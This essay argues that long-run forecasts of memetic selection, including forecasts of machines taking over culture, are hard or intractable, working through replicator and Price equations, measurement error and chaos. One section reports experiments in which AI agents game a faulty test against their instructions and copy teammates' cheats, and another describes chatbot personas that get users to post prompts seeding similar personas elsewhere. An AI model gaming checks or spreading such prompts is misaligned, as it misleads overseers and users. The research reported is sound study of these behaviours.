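# The case against forecasting the long-run outcome of memetic selection

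## What a forecast of memetic selection has to predict

Memetic selection is the change in the shares of competing ideas, practices and technologies that occurs because people or machines copy some of them more than others. Since the nineteenth century, a number of writers have used this idea, under various names, to forecast where history is going. In the boldest of their forecasts, machines end up in the place that living things hold now. The argument against these forecasts is that nobody can make them with numbers, because too many of the relevant variables are unobserved and too much depends on inventions that do not exist yet. The strength of that argument depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict.

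### Memes and replicators

The vocabulary comes from *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* by the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976). Dawkins argued that evolution by selection requires replicators, which need not be genes. A replicator is anything that leaves copies and whose features affect how many it leaves. Dawkins proposed that tunes, catch-phrases and ways of building arches are replicators too, and coined the word "meme" for them. In its broad sense the word covers anything that passes by copying from one mind, document or machine to another, including design files as well as songs. Successful memes, like successful genes, combine longevity, fecundity (many copies) and copying fidelity, and Dawkins thought fecundity mattered much more than the lifespan of any single copy.

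Dawkins was less sure about fidelity, since a scientist who passes on an idea usually changes it. In a note to the 1989 edition he added that he did not know whether human culture "really does have what it takes" to support a Darwinian process. In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2018) collected the main objections to the concept while defending it. The objection that matters most to a forecaster comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber. When a chain of people copy a slightly wonky five-pointed star, the drawings drift towards a regular star, because each person recognises the shape and redraws it from memory. Regular stars become more common even if nobody copies them more often than wonky ones. Dawkins counts this as high-fidelity copying that corrects its own errors, but Sperber denies that it is copying at all. Either way, a forecaster using a model that contains only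 selection would wrongly attribute the change to a copying advantage.

### The takeover idea

The forecast predates the word "meme". In June 1863 Samuel Butler, signing himself "Cellarius", sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler observed that machinery had gone from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* while animals had hardly changed, and argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. People want better machines and keep making them, so machine supremacy was "simply a question of time". But Butler conceded that machines would depend on people for their continued existence until they had reproductive organs of a sort "which we are hardly yet able to conceive", so the first takeover forecast relied on an invention that he could not describe.

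The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith proposed a mechanism for such a change in *Genetic Takeover*, his 1982 book on the origin of life. He suggested that the first replicators were clay crystals, which grow, break and grow again, possibly passing on the flaws in their structure. Organic molecules that clung to the clay and helped it grow could eventually have copied themselves without it and replaced it. The precedent is weak, though. Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of passages about the theory, includes the verdict of the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who found no convincing demonstration of heredity in clay and preferred to look elsewhere. It also includes the physicist Paul Davies's view that the principle of genetic takeover is sound whether or not the first replicators were clay. That seems fair, but the principle shows only that one medium of inheritance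 can replace another, not how often this happens or how long it takes.

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the principle to culture in *Human Culture* (1987), a paper for an artificial-life workshop at Los Alamos, and then in the book *Mind Children* (1988). He considered the takeover complete when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. He expected them to become as complex as human beings "within the next century", but acknowledged that we see the road ahead "only dimly". Moravec (1998) described a later timetable of his own as probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

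In *Temes* (2010), Blackmore defined a third replicator, "temes" (she later wrote "tremes"), as digital information that machines store, copy, vary and select. A printing press only copies, since people still write the books and choose which ones to reprint. Search engines had begun to do some of the choosing. In *Artificial, Self-Replicating Meme Machines* (2009), she wrote that the decisive step would be machines that build more of themselves, after which people would be dispensable. She did not always treat one ending as settled, and in *Dangerous Memes; or, What the Pandorans let loose* she imagined many planets on which a species learns to imitate, only some of which survive the danger.

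Tyler, who writes a blog on memetics, called the whole sequence a "memetic takeover", meaning that culture carried in machines displaces gene-based life. In Tyler's account, the storage medium drives the change. Organisms have no easy way to write to DNA. Brains are easy to write to, but their contents die with them unless someone passes them on, and machines remove that limit. He wrote that "the future belongs to" memes and thought the change might come surprisingly quickly, but he gave no date, share or rate.

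These writers disagree about whether people can steer the process. Dawkins ended his chapter by claiming that humans, alone among the products of replicators, have foresight and can "rebel". Moravec thought we had acquired partial sight and could nudge evolution towards more of it. Blackmore, replying to a reader of her essay, said that we can affect a vast dynamic process from inside it but cannot control it. If Dawkins is right, the outcome depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, and a forecaster has to predict those too.

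### The equation and a worked example

The simplest model that turns any of this into numbers is the replicator equation. For copying in discrete rounds it reads:

next share = present share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Fitness here is the average number of copies a variant leaves per round in a given environment, and mean fitness is the average over all variants, weighted by their shares. Dividing by mean fitness keeps the shares adding up to one. A variant's share grows if and only if its fitness is above the mean.

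Suppose that 1% of people hold a meme and 99% hold its rival, and that the meme leaves 1.05 copies for every one the rival leaves. Mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.0005, so after one round the meme's share is 0.0105 ÷ 1.0005, or about 1.05%. Dividing the meme's equation by the rival's cancels the mean, so the ratio of the meme's share to the rival's grows by a factor of 1.05 each round. The ratio starts at 1/99 and reaches 1, an even split, when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. The meme has only about 10% of the population after 50 rounds and half after 94, and it takes another 94 to reach 99%.

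The answer is in rounds, so a forecaster has to know how long each round lasts to convert it into years. Ninety-four rounds take about three months if people copy the meme daily, but about 2,350 years if parents pass it to their children once every 25 years.

The result looks like a forecast of takeover from a tiny advantage, and as arithmetic it is beyond dispute. But it rests on four assumptions:

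- The 5% advantage is constant, however many people hold the meme and whatever happens to laws, prices or tastes.
- There are exactly two types.
- No new type ever appears.
- Chance plays no part, so that the shares move exactly as the equation dictates.

The example also assumes the 5%, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. Critics quoted by Tyler (2011) complain that memetic explanations usually amount to saying that a meme spread because it was good at spreading, whereas a geneticist can often predict a gene's fate from its known effects on survival and reproduction. Tyler replied that there are now some nice books on why some ideas spread and others do not. The complaint is right about the common practice of inferring the 5% from a meme's past spread and then citing it to explain that same spread, which explains nothing. The 5% is useful for prediction only if it comes from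 another source, such as an experiment, or if it holds up on later data that weren't used to estimate it.

### Variants, traits and media

A forecaster can use the equation to predict three different things. The first is which variant wins, such as one of several competing religions or software products. The second is which traits spread, regardless of which variants carry them. The third is the medium, meaning whether the surviving memes are stored mainly in brains, on paper or in machines.

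Dawkins gives a good example of a prediction about traits. Most people sing "for the sake of auld lang syne", although Burns wrote "for auld lang syne". He attributes this to the hissing "s" and hard "k" of "sake", which carry across a crowded room, so that people unsure of the words pick up the version they can hear. The same should happen with other songs, so he proposed that a few people start singing "God saves our gracious Queen" to see whether it catches on. Even if it did, no one could tell from that which songs will be popular in a century.

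Takeover forecasts are about which medium will carry most of culture. Tyler points out that the typewriter displaced the pen without descending from it, which is a reason to separate questions about media from questions about particular lineages (a lineage is a replicator and all its descendants). Someone could correctly predict that machines will carry most of culture without knowing which machines or which culture.

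The medium may be somewhat easier to predict than a single variant because errors about individual variants may cancel out, but an error about something that affects all machines at once, such as the price of electricity, will not. The replicator equation holds exactly for a group of variants as well as for a single one, provided that "fitness" means the average fitness within the group. But that average changes as the mix inside the group changes, even when every member's fitness is fixed.

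Forecasts about the medium are also difficult because it is unclear what to count. Dawkins noted that memes have nothing quite like the rival versions of a gene that compete for one slot on a chromosome; they compete for attention, column-inches and shelf space. A takeover means that one kind of replicator, or its descendants, comes to make up nearly the whole population, so a forecast of one has to define that population. In 2010 Blackmore judged that computers already stored and copied vast amounts of information with extraordinary fidelity, while people still did most of the varying and selecting. A takeover might therefore have been far along if measured by stored copies, though it had barely begun if measured by choices about what to copy.

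### The thesis

The strongest form of the intractability thesis covers every question about the long-run outcome of memetic selection, whether about variants, traits or media. According to it, no forecaster can give a share, a date or a probability that deserves more trust than an uninformed guess, and no data or computing power they could realistically obtain would change that.

The case against forecasting does not apply to short-run forecasts. It applies equally to someone who puts the chance of a machine takeover at 1% and someone who puts it at 90%, since both have made numerical forecasts. It could turn out to be false, and a record of long-run numerical forecasts that reliably beat a crude baseline would be strong evidence against it. If present-day arguments that selection favours machines held up, the case would apply at most to questions of timing and detail.

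Four different things could make the thesis true, and they call for different responses.

A hidden variable is a factor that exists now and affects the outcome but is missing from the model or unmeasured. Suppose that in the worked example some unnoticed drawback of holding the meme reduces its copying by 6%. Its relative fitness is then 1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987, and after 94 rounds about 0.3% of the population holds it instead of half. Forecasters can correct this error by finding the variable and measuring it, though that may be expensive.

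Sensitivity to small differences is a separate problem, because it can make a forecast wrong even when the model is complete. The effect is small in the worked example, where a starting share of 1.1% instead of 1% brings the halfway point forward by two rounds. But when a meme's fitness depends on how many people already hold it, as with a messaging app that is useless until one's friends install it, two nearly identical starting points can lead to different winners.

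Chance would remain even if a forecaster knew every variable exactly. The usual model of chance in a contest between two types is the Moran process, which *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* sets out. At each step, one individual is chosen to reproduce, with probability proportional to its reproductive rate, and its copy replaces another individual chosen at random. This repeats until only one type is left. The natural output is a fixation probability, which *Mutant fixation in the presence of a natural enemy* defines as the probability that a newly introduced mutant spreads and replaces the resident type. Chance therefore rules out certainty about the outcome, but does not by itself prevent a forecaster from giving odds.

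Future developments are inventions, events or decisions that do not exist yet, so they cannot be measured. Suppose that at round 60 someone invents a third variant with a fitness of 1.20, starting with 0.1% of the population. The original meme was on course to reach half the population at round 94, but it now peaks at about 39% around round 91 and then declines. All the data available at round zero were correct. The problem of future developments seems to me the strongest support for the thesis, and it is also where the thesis comes closest to being a claim about more than intractability.

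### Hard, intractable, undecidable, impossible

The differences between "hard", "intractable" and "impossible" matter here, though people who write about prediction often use the words interchangeably. A forecast is hard if known methods and obtainable data would produce it with considerable effort. It is intractable if an answer exists in principle but no forecaster could get the data or do the computation needed. (Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for problems whose solution time grows too fast with their size.) It is impossible if no method could succeed with any amount of resources, which is what Karl Popper argued about predicting the future growth of knowledge.

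A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single procedure answers every one of them correctly in finite time. Two theorems establish related results for processes similar to memetic selection. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) constructed a case of the continuous-time replicator equation, with fitnesses that depend on the shares of the other types, in which the changing shares can simulate any computer program. Determining whether the population ever enters a given region is then as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no general procedure can do. For a closely related process in discrete rounds, they proved only that it can simulate computations of bounded size, and left open whether it can simulate any program. The construction is highly artificial and gives no reason to think that ordinary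 cultural competition has the same structure.

In *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*, the mathematician Troy Day (2011) asked whether a theory of biological evolution could predict which states a population will ever reach if no data were missing and nothing unexpected happened. This is possible in a closed model, which has a fixed and finite list of types, because the population must eventually settle down or repeat itself, and one can run the model until it does. In an open-ended model, where new types can keep appearing without limit, a complete theory exists only if evolution is "progressive", which roughly means that one can number the possible states so that the number always rises. One can then check whether a given state ever occurs by running the model until the count passes that state's number. If the state has not occurred by then, it never will.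 The theorem covers any process that can be described as a rule on whole numbers, so it applies to digital text as well as to DNA.

Both results concern what will *ever* happen, so they give the thesis only limited support. Day assumes that the rule that produces each generation from the last is known, and anyone who knows the rule can run it for a thousand generations and check the result. Whether machines will ever carry most of culture might be undecidable in some model, but whether they will do so by 2100 is decidable in any model whose rule can be computed step by step. If forecasters can't answer the question about 2100, it is because they don't know the rule or the starting point.

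## Finding the variables the model leaves out

A forecaster who does not know the rule by which shares change can try to infer it from past copying. This requires separating the effect of selection from everything else that changes a culture between rounds. In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the two exactly, for songs and software as well as for genes. Anything that changes the outcome has to act through one of the equation's terms, so they are a good place to start looking for missing variables.

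### The Price equation

The replicator equation follows the shares of variants, whereas the Price equation follows the average of some measurable trait, such as the length of the stories that people retell. In words:

change in the average = change because some variants leave more copies + change because copies differ from their originals

The derivation is short, and the notation here is the one that Frank (2012) uses in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Let qᵢ be the share of variant i, wᵢ its fitness, w̄ the mean fitness and zᵢ the variant's value of the trait. By the replicator equation, the share of the next population that descends from variant i is qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ ÷ w̄. Descendants may differ from their ancestors, so let zᵢ′ be the average trait among them. The population average then goes from z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ to z̄′ = Σqᵢ′zᵢ′. Subtracting the old average from the new one, and adding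 and subtracting Σqᵢ′zᵢ, gives:

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Only the shares change in the first sum, and only the traits change in the second. Replacing qᵢ′ with qᵢwᵢ ÷ w̄ and multiplying through by w̄ gives the usual form:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term is the covariance of fitness with the trait. It is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term is the average difference between copy and original, weighted by the number of copies each variant leaves.

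Suppose that half of all stories have 100 words and half have 200. The short ones leave 1.2 copies per round, the long ones leave 0.8, and everyone who retells a story drops ten words. Mean fitness is 1 and the average length starts at 150 words. Selection changes the shares to 60% short and 40% long, which lowers the average to 140 words, and forgetting lowers it to 130, so each term of the equation equals −10.

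Critics of the equation, among them Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, dismiss it as a mathematical tautology. Frank agrees, and points out that he described it that way before they did. The equation is exact because it only rearranges quantities that somebody has already measured, so it contains no forecast.

### Why the equation does not run forward by itself

To find the average length after a second round, the forecaster needs to know how many copies the new 90-word and 190-word stories leave, and how many words people drop from them. The first round's results include neither. If people find 90-word stories too thin to be worth retelling, the covariance could change sign.

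Biologists say that a description of evolution has "dynamic sufficiency" if it contains enough information to calculate one step after another. The Price equation alone does not have it, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin was apparently the first to notice, according to *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*. Adding an equation for the covariance doesn't solve the problem. As *Evolutionary games* (2018) explains, calculating the mean requires the variance, calculating the variance requires the third moment (which measures how lopsided the distribution is), and so on without end.

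The problem shows up even in the simplest case, where copying is perfect and the trait of interest is fitness itself. Under the equation, mean fitness then rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Take two populations of memes. In the first, half the memes have a fitness of 0.90 and half have 1.10. In the second, 80% have 0.95 and 20% have 1.20. Both have a mean of 1.00 and a variance of 0.01, so both means rise to 1.01 after one round. But after 20 rounds the first population has a mean fitness of about 1.10 and the second about 1.19. A forecaster who knew only the starting mean and variance could not have predicted this difference.

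Assuming that the variances and covariances stay constant works for a while. *Treating symptomatic infections and the co-evolution of virulence and drug resistance* compares predictions based on this assumption with a simulated epidemic of 20 strains. The predicted directions of change were right at first, but for some traits the mismatch with the simulation grew as the mix of strains changed.

The best reply is that dynamic sufficiency depends on what the forecaster assumes, as Frank argues at length. Given the same assumptions, the Price equation can be run forward just as far as any other model. *On mathematical theory of selection* (2008) gives formulas for calculating the average of any trait at any later time from the whole initial distribution and the model's growth rates. The difficulty disappears when there are only two types because, as *A stochastic version of the Price equation*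 points out, the mean alone then determines the distribution.

This reply is correct, but the whole initial distribution is hard to measure. If a third variant with a fitness of 1.30 and a share of 0.1% is added to the first population, the variance rises by less than 1%, which is too little for any survey to detect. Yet that variant makes up more than half the population after 38 rounds. In the long run the average depends on the fittest variant present, however rare it is, and a sample is most likely to miss the rare variants.

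### How errors in fitness compound

Even with only two memes and a constant advantage, the forecaster has to measure that advantage. Suppose two memes start with equal shares, and the best estimate of the first meme's fitness relative to the second's is 1.00, give or take 2%. If the true value is 1.02, the ratio of the first meme's share to the second's after 200 rounds is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, so the first meme has 98% of the population. If the true value is 0.98, the ratio is about 0.018 and the first meme has less than 2%.

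| Rounds | First meme's share if its relative fitness is 0.98 | Share if it is 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27% | 73% |
| 100 | 12% | 88% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |

The logarithm of the ratio is the number of rounds times the logarithm of relative fitness, so an error in fitness adds the same amount to the logarithm's error each round. Errors grow faster in a chaotic system, where they multiply. To narrow the range after 200 rounds to between 45% and 55%, the forecaster would have to know the relative fitness to within about 0.1%.

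If the number of copies per holder varies randomly with a mean and variance of one, estimating the difference between two memes' average copies per holder to within 2%, with 95% confidence, takes about 19,000 holders of each. Estimating it to within 0.1% takes about 7.7 million of each. A large social network has that many users, so sampling error alone does not make the forecast intractable, at least online.

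A better objection is that errors might cancel. If the advantage fluctuated independently from round to round, with a standard deviation of 2% around zero, the first meme's share after 200 rounds would typically be between about 43% and 57%. The wide range in the table arises only when the error has the same sign every round. But an omitted variable tends to produce that kind of error, because whatever the forecaster overlooked usually persists from one round to the next.

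### When the environment changes the winner

An omitted variable can reverse a forecast as well as widen its range. Suppose meme A and its rival spread through two channels, a public feed and private messages. Each copy of A leaves an average of 1.10 copies per round in the feed and 0.90 in private messages, while each copy of the rival leaves 1.00 in both. If the feed carries 70% of the traffic, A's average fitness is 0.7 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 1.04, so A wins. If the feed's share falls to 30%, A's average fitness falls to 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.96, and the rival wins even though neither meme has changed.

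If both memes start at equal shares and the feed carries 70% of the traffic for 50 rounds, meme A reaches 88% of the population, and a forecaster who extrapolates expects 98% by round 100. But if the traffic shifts at round 50, A falls to 48% by round 100 and about 11% by round 150. Collecting more data in the first 50 rounds would have made the estimate of A's 4% advantage more precise, but it would not have helped predict this decline, because the split in traffic was constant during those rounds.

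A reversal of this kind occurred in a recent set of experiments with AI agents (programs that use tools and act with little human direction). In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents and six frontier models, to study how agents learn reward hacking from each other. Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which an agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents were instructed not to bypass tests or tailor code to them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent whose code passed the faulty test had almost certainly cheated, and language models acting as blind reviewers checked the flagged cases.

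When the agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, into teams of 4 and 16. Team members could open a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round, in which code that passed the tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

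The cheating rate measured in lone agents failed to predict the rate in teams even in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no cheat to copy. In that round, 133 of 408 team agents (33%) cheated. A further experiment traced the difference to a single sentence that only the team agents had received, which said that a submission would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who received that sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed it for team agents and left the record empty, only 4 of 68 cheated. Someone forecasting from the first experiment would have had no reason to include that sentence as a variable.

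Rates measured in groups also did not always carry over from one problem to another. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting too.

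The tasks were artificial, no agent could pass them honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But they are good evidence that a model with fixed weights can go from rarely adopting a practice to nearly always adopting it because of a change in what it reads.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is messier. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes chatbot personas that encourage their users to post "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts and found almost nothing matching the pattern before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been public since May 2024, so Lopez blames the surge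 on a March 27 update to the model. The phenomenon cooled noticeably after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7, although the company brought it back within days.

If that is right, a growth rate measured in May 2025 would have depended on one company's release schedule. The evidence is suggestive at best, since Lopez searched by hand, had no count of users who saw a seed and ignored it, and relied on timing to choose between updates that came two weeks apart. The dependence on one version was also only partial, since about half of the few seeds Lopez tried on ChatGPT 5 still worked, and users often moved personas to other companies' models. GPT-4o seems to have mattered a lot for starting cases and less for keeping them going.

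### What counts as a copy

The fitnesses were given in all the worked examples. Measuring a fitness means counting copies. Biologists do this routinely for genes, but it is often unclear what to count for memes.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one meme. In *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology who began as a meme enthusiast, asks whether wearing a baseball cap "backwards" means turning it exactly 180 degrees or allows some slack. The problem is more serious with Vaid's cheats. In the first experiment, every agent who cheated wrote original code, so anyone searching for copied text would have concluded that nothing had spread. In *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez, Raymond Douglas argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is more like a symptom. If he is right, counting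 personas and counting seeds could give quite different fitnesses for what is supposedly one meme.

Ancestry is often no clearer than the unit. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, describes two researchers who pass an idea for a theory back and forth, each revising it after hearing from the other. The influence is mutual, so neither is the ancestor and copies cannot be counted. Counting renditions of a song instead of people avoids this problem, since a later rendition cannot influence an earlier one, but each rendition may draw on a great many earlier ones. Nettle also points out that a political slogan may win people over when they first hear it but lose them when it is debated. Its fitness then depends on how many conversations in a network consist of sound bites, which is another hidden variable.

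The model also leaves out transformation by the receiver, which Sperber's star-drawing example illustrates. In experiments where each participant reproduces the previous participant's version, the result often bears little relation to the original after a few steps. Each participant has exactly one successor, so these chains involve no selection, yet the changes go in consistent directions. In the Price equation, these changes belong to the second term, which is usually close to zero for genes.

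Nettle ran three simulations to show what this does to inference. In each, 1,000 singers per generation learned from five singers of the previous one, for 20 generations, and songs became steadily simpler:

- In the first, learners preferred singers with simpler songs.
- In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the details.
- In the third, they preferred singers with complex songs but forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway.

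The three curves look almost identical, and a forecaster extending them only a little further could ignore the difference between the cases. But if someone invented sound recording and learners stopped forgetting, songs would go on getting simpler in the first case, stop changing in the second and become more complex in the third. The forecaster could not tell which to expect from the past curve alone.

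Transformation does not always make forecasting harder. If people everywhere redraw irregular stars as regular ones, a forecaster can safely predict regular stars without knowing who copies whom. Sperber calls such end points attractors. When an attractor is strong and human perception or memory keeps it stable, its effect may be easier to predict than the outcome of competition between memes. This helps with predicting the forms of drawn stars and stories, but much less with technologies that people redesign on purpose.

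Deliberate redesign is the last measurement problem. Gabora (2018), in *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework*, argues that cultural variation is strategic and creative rather than random, and that people pass on the changes they make. To that extent, the mix of variants reflects the thinking that produced them rather than selection among them. Tyler answers in *Memetics Criticisms* that selection can still decide between designed products, as it did when the VHS video format beat Betamax. Both points seem right. A forecaster would have needed to know both what engineers would build and what customers would buy.

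Redesign also makes present fitness a poor predictor of future success. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Without further assumptions, mean fitness need not rise and can fall towards zero. Long-run success depends on how good a system's descendants are at designing successful descendants, which can't be inferred from the system's own number of copies. Harris recovers the familiar result, in which fitness approaches the highest reachable level, by assuming that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. Whether real systems would meet the second condition depends on their design and can't be determined by counting past copies.

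In *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, Gabora (2011) goes further and holds that cultural fitness has no objective basis. That is too strong as a general claim. A company can count how often users forward an unaltered file, and that count is an objective measure of the file's fitness. But copies are easy to count only in narrow cases like this one, and a takeover forecast concerns nearly everything that people and machines copy.

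### Why memetics faltered

Memetics was meant to become the science that measured such things. Its main journal, the *Journal of Memetics*, started in 1997 and closed in 2005 because it received too few good submissions, according to *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015). Bruce Edmonds, one of its editors, had warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* (2002) that the field would be "selected out" unless it soon became more than a conceptual framework. His article in the final issue explained why the analogy between genes and memes had failed to produce substantive results. Even Blackmore, in *Why is there still no science of memes?*, conceded that no thriving science had appeared, but maintained that other fields had confirmed several key predictions of memetics.

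Critics complained that the reasoning was circular because a meme's past spread was the only evidence of its fitness, and this was probably a large part of the trouble. Twenty years later, a commenter on Lopez's post similarly argued that an analysis that treats people as black boxes cannot predict how virulent a meme will be, because people's reasons for passing things on are mostly psychological.

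Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson founded a research tradition, to which Alex Mesoudi belongs, that does not depend on memes being replicators. Researchers in this tradition borrow models from population genetics but focus more on how people learn: whom they copy, what they prefer to copy and how they alter it. Boyd and Richerson's early models include both a tendency to imitate successful people and "guided variation", in which learners modify what they have acquired. Researchers can estimate these tendencies in experiments. Nettle cites an experiment on disgusting stories in which Eriksson and Coultas measured the two terms of the Price equation separately. They recorded which stories participants chose to read (selection) and how participants' retellings differed from the versions they had received (transmission), and found that both favoured disgust.

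Results like these let us make limited predictions. Under conditions like those of the experiment, we can expect the next retelling to be a little more disgusting than the last. We cannot use them to predict how common any idea will be a century from now, and most researchers in this area do not claim that we can.

### When adding the missing variable works

The natural reply to all of this is that a forecaster can find the hidden variables and put them in. There is a standard way to do so. If fitness depends on a second trait y as well as on z, one can estimate both effects by regression, writing fitness as w = β₁z + β₂y + ε, where ε is whatever remains unexplained. Frank substitutes this into the selection part of the Price equation and obtains:

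w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(y, z)

Suppose that short stories spread faster partly because they tend to be funnier. If z is length and y is humour, the first term is the effect of length itself and the second is the effect of the humour correlated with it. A forecaster who leaves out humour will attribute the whole advantage to brevity and underestimate how fast a long, funny story would spread.

Adding variables can also introduce errors. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), Matthijs van Veelen notes that Price-type equations can be underspecified or overspecified, as in ordinary statistics. An underspecified equation omits real dependencies, and an overspecified one fits noise. Regression also can't estimate the effect of a variable that stayed constant in the data, like the traffic split in the first 50 rounds of the two-channel example.

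Experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter changes the variable. Vaid found both the acceptance sentence and remedies by adding and removing features one at a time. In teams with one cheater and no accepted label on the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 after two warnings. Someone who runs such a system can use these results with some confidence because they control what goes into the instructions and the record, and an outside forecaster doesn't.

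A forecaster on the outside also has to predict the new variable, and this is where the reply most often fails. Return to the two channels and suppose that the forecaster has discovered both of them and measured every fitness in them perfectly. All that remains unknown is the feed's future share of the traffic, which might settle anywhere between 40% and 60%. Meme A's average fitness then lies between 0.98 and 1.02, and its share after 200 rounds lies between 2% and 98%. That is the same range as before anyone knew about the channels. The forecaster has explained the past completely and replaced a question about memes with a question about traffic, which may be no easier. (Models of AI timelines have a similar problem with inputs that nobody measures.)

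The reply does succeed when the added variable is easier to predict than the outcome, either because it changes slowly or because someone has fixed it in advance. It also succeeds when the variable cannot change the outcome. If A's fitness were 1.10 in the feed and 1.02 in private messages, A would beat its rival under any split of traffic, so the forecaster could name the winner without knowing the split. The date would still be uncertain, because A would need between 49 and 233 rounds to go from an equal share to 99%. The forecast would also hold only while those were the only two channels.

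## Testing how fast small errors grow

Suppose the forecaster has found every hidden variable and knows the exact rule by which shares change, and that this rule stays fixed and involves no chance. The forecaster still has to measure the starting shares, and no measurement is perfect. The error hardly matters while fitness is constant, but it can matter enormously when a meme's fitness depends on what everyone else is doing.

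### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, every move beats one rival and loses to the other. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) gives the example of a television audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. Suppose broadcasters copy each other's formats. Each format leaves one copy per round, plus 0.1 times the share of the format it beats, minus 0.1 times the share of the format it loses to. If sports starts with 60% of the schedule and the other two have 20% each, sports leaves 1.00 copies, news 0.96 and drama 1.04, so drama spreads. News does best once drama is common, and sports does best once news is common.

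No format ever wins, and near an even split the three shares take about 109 rounds to complete a cycle. In the continuous-time replicator equation, the product of the shares stays constant, so they repeat the same loop for ever. In discrete rounds, the product falls slightly each time, so the loop widens. With other payoffs, the shares can spiral inwards to a stable mix. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* mentions male lizards' mating strategies and models of how prices vary between sellers as applications of the same structure.

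A regular cycle does little to hinder forecasting. A small error in the starting state causes a small error in timing, which grows by about the same amount with each cycle.

### From cycles to chaos

A system is chaotic if its paths stay within limits but any two that start almost together separate, on average, at an exponential rate. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures that rate. If λ is 0.1 per round, a small error grows by about 10.5% per round.

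In continuous time, chaos needs at least four types. The shares of three types add up to one, so two numbers describe the whole population, and its path lies on a flat surface where paths cannot cross. A fourth type adds a third dimension, so paths can pass over and under each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms reported simulations of chaos with four types in *Chaos in game dynamics* (1992). In *Chaos and the Explanatory Significance of Equilibrium* (1993), he raised a single payoff and tracked the shares. With the payoff at 2.4, the shares settled down. At 2.55 they went round a loop, at 3.885 they took two circuits to return to the same point, and at 4 they took four. At 5 they never repeated, and a small error doubled about every 100 units of time. Some of the other payoffs in this game are as large as 1,000, but Skyrms also gives a game with payoffs between −1.05 and 1.75 that corresponds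 to another apparently chaotic system.

Sato and colleagues found chaos in rock-paper-scissors. In their model, two players meet repeatedly and each shifts towards the moves that have scored well, which produces a pair of linked replicator equations. When ties score zero, the players' habits change in regular patterns. When a tie gives one player half a point and takes half a point from the other, the players' starting habits determine whether the pattern is regular or chaotic. In one series of runs, the first player started with rock at 50% and the rest split between paper and scissors. The path was chaotic when paper started at 4% and regular when it started at 5%. The largest Lyapunov exponent they measured was about 0.06 per unit of time.

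They also suggest why chaos might be common among clever competitors. If one player learns in a regular way, an opponent can extrapolate the pattern and profit from it. They therefore conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, since neither leaves a pattern to exploit. If that holds for culture too, a fashion cycle that anyone could forecast would attract people who make money by disrupting it.

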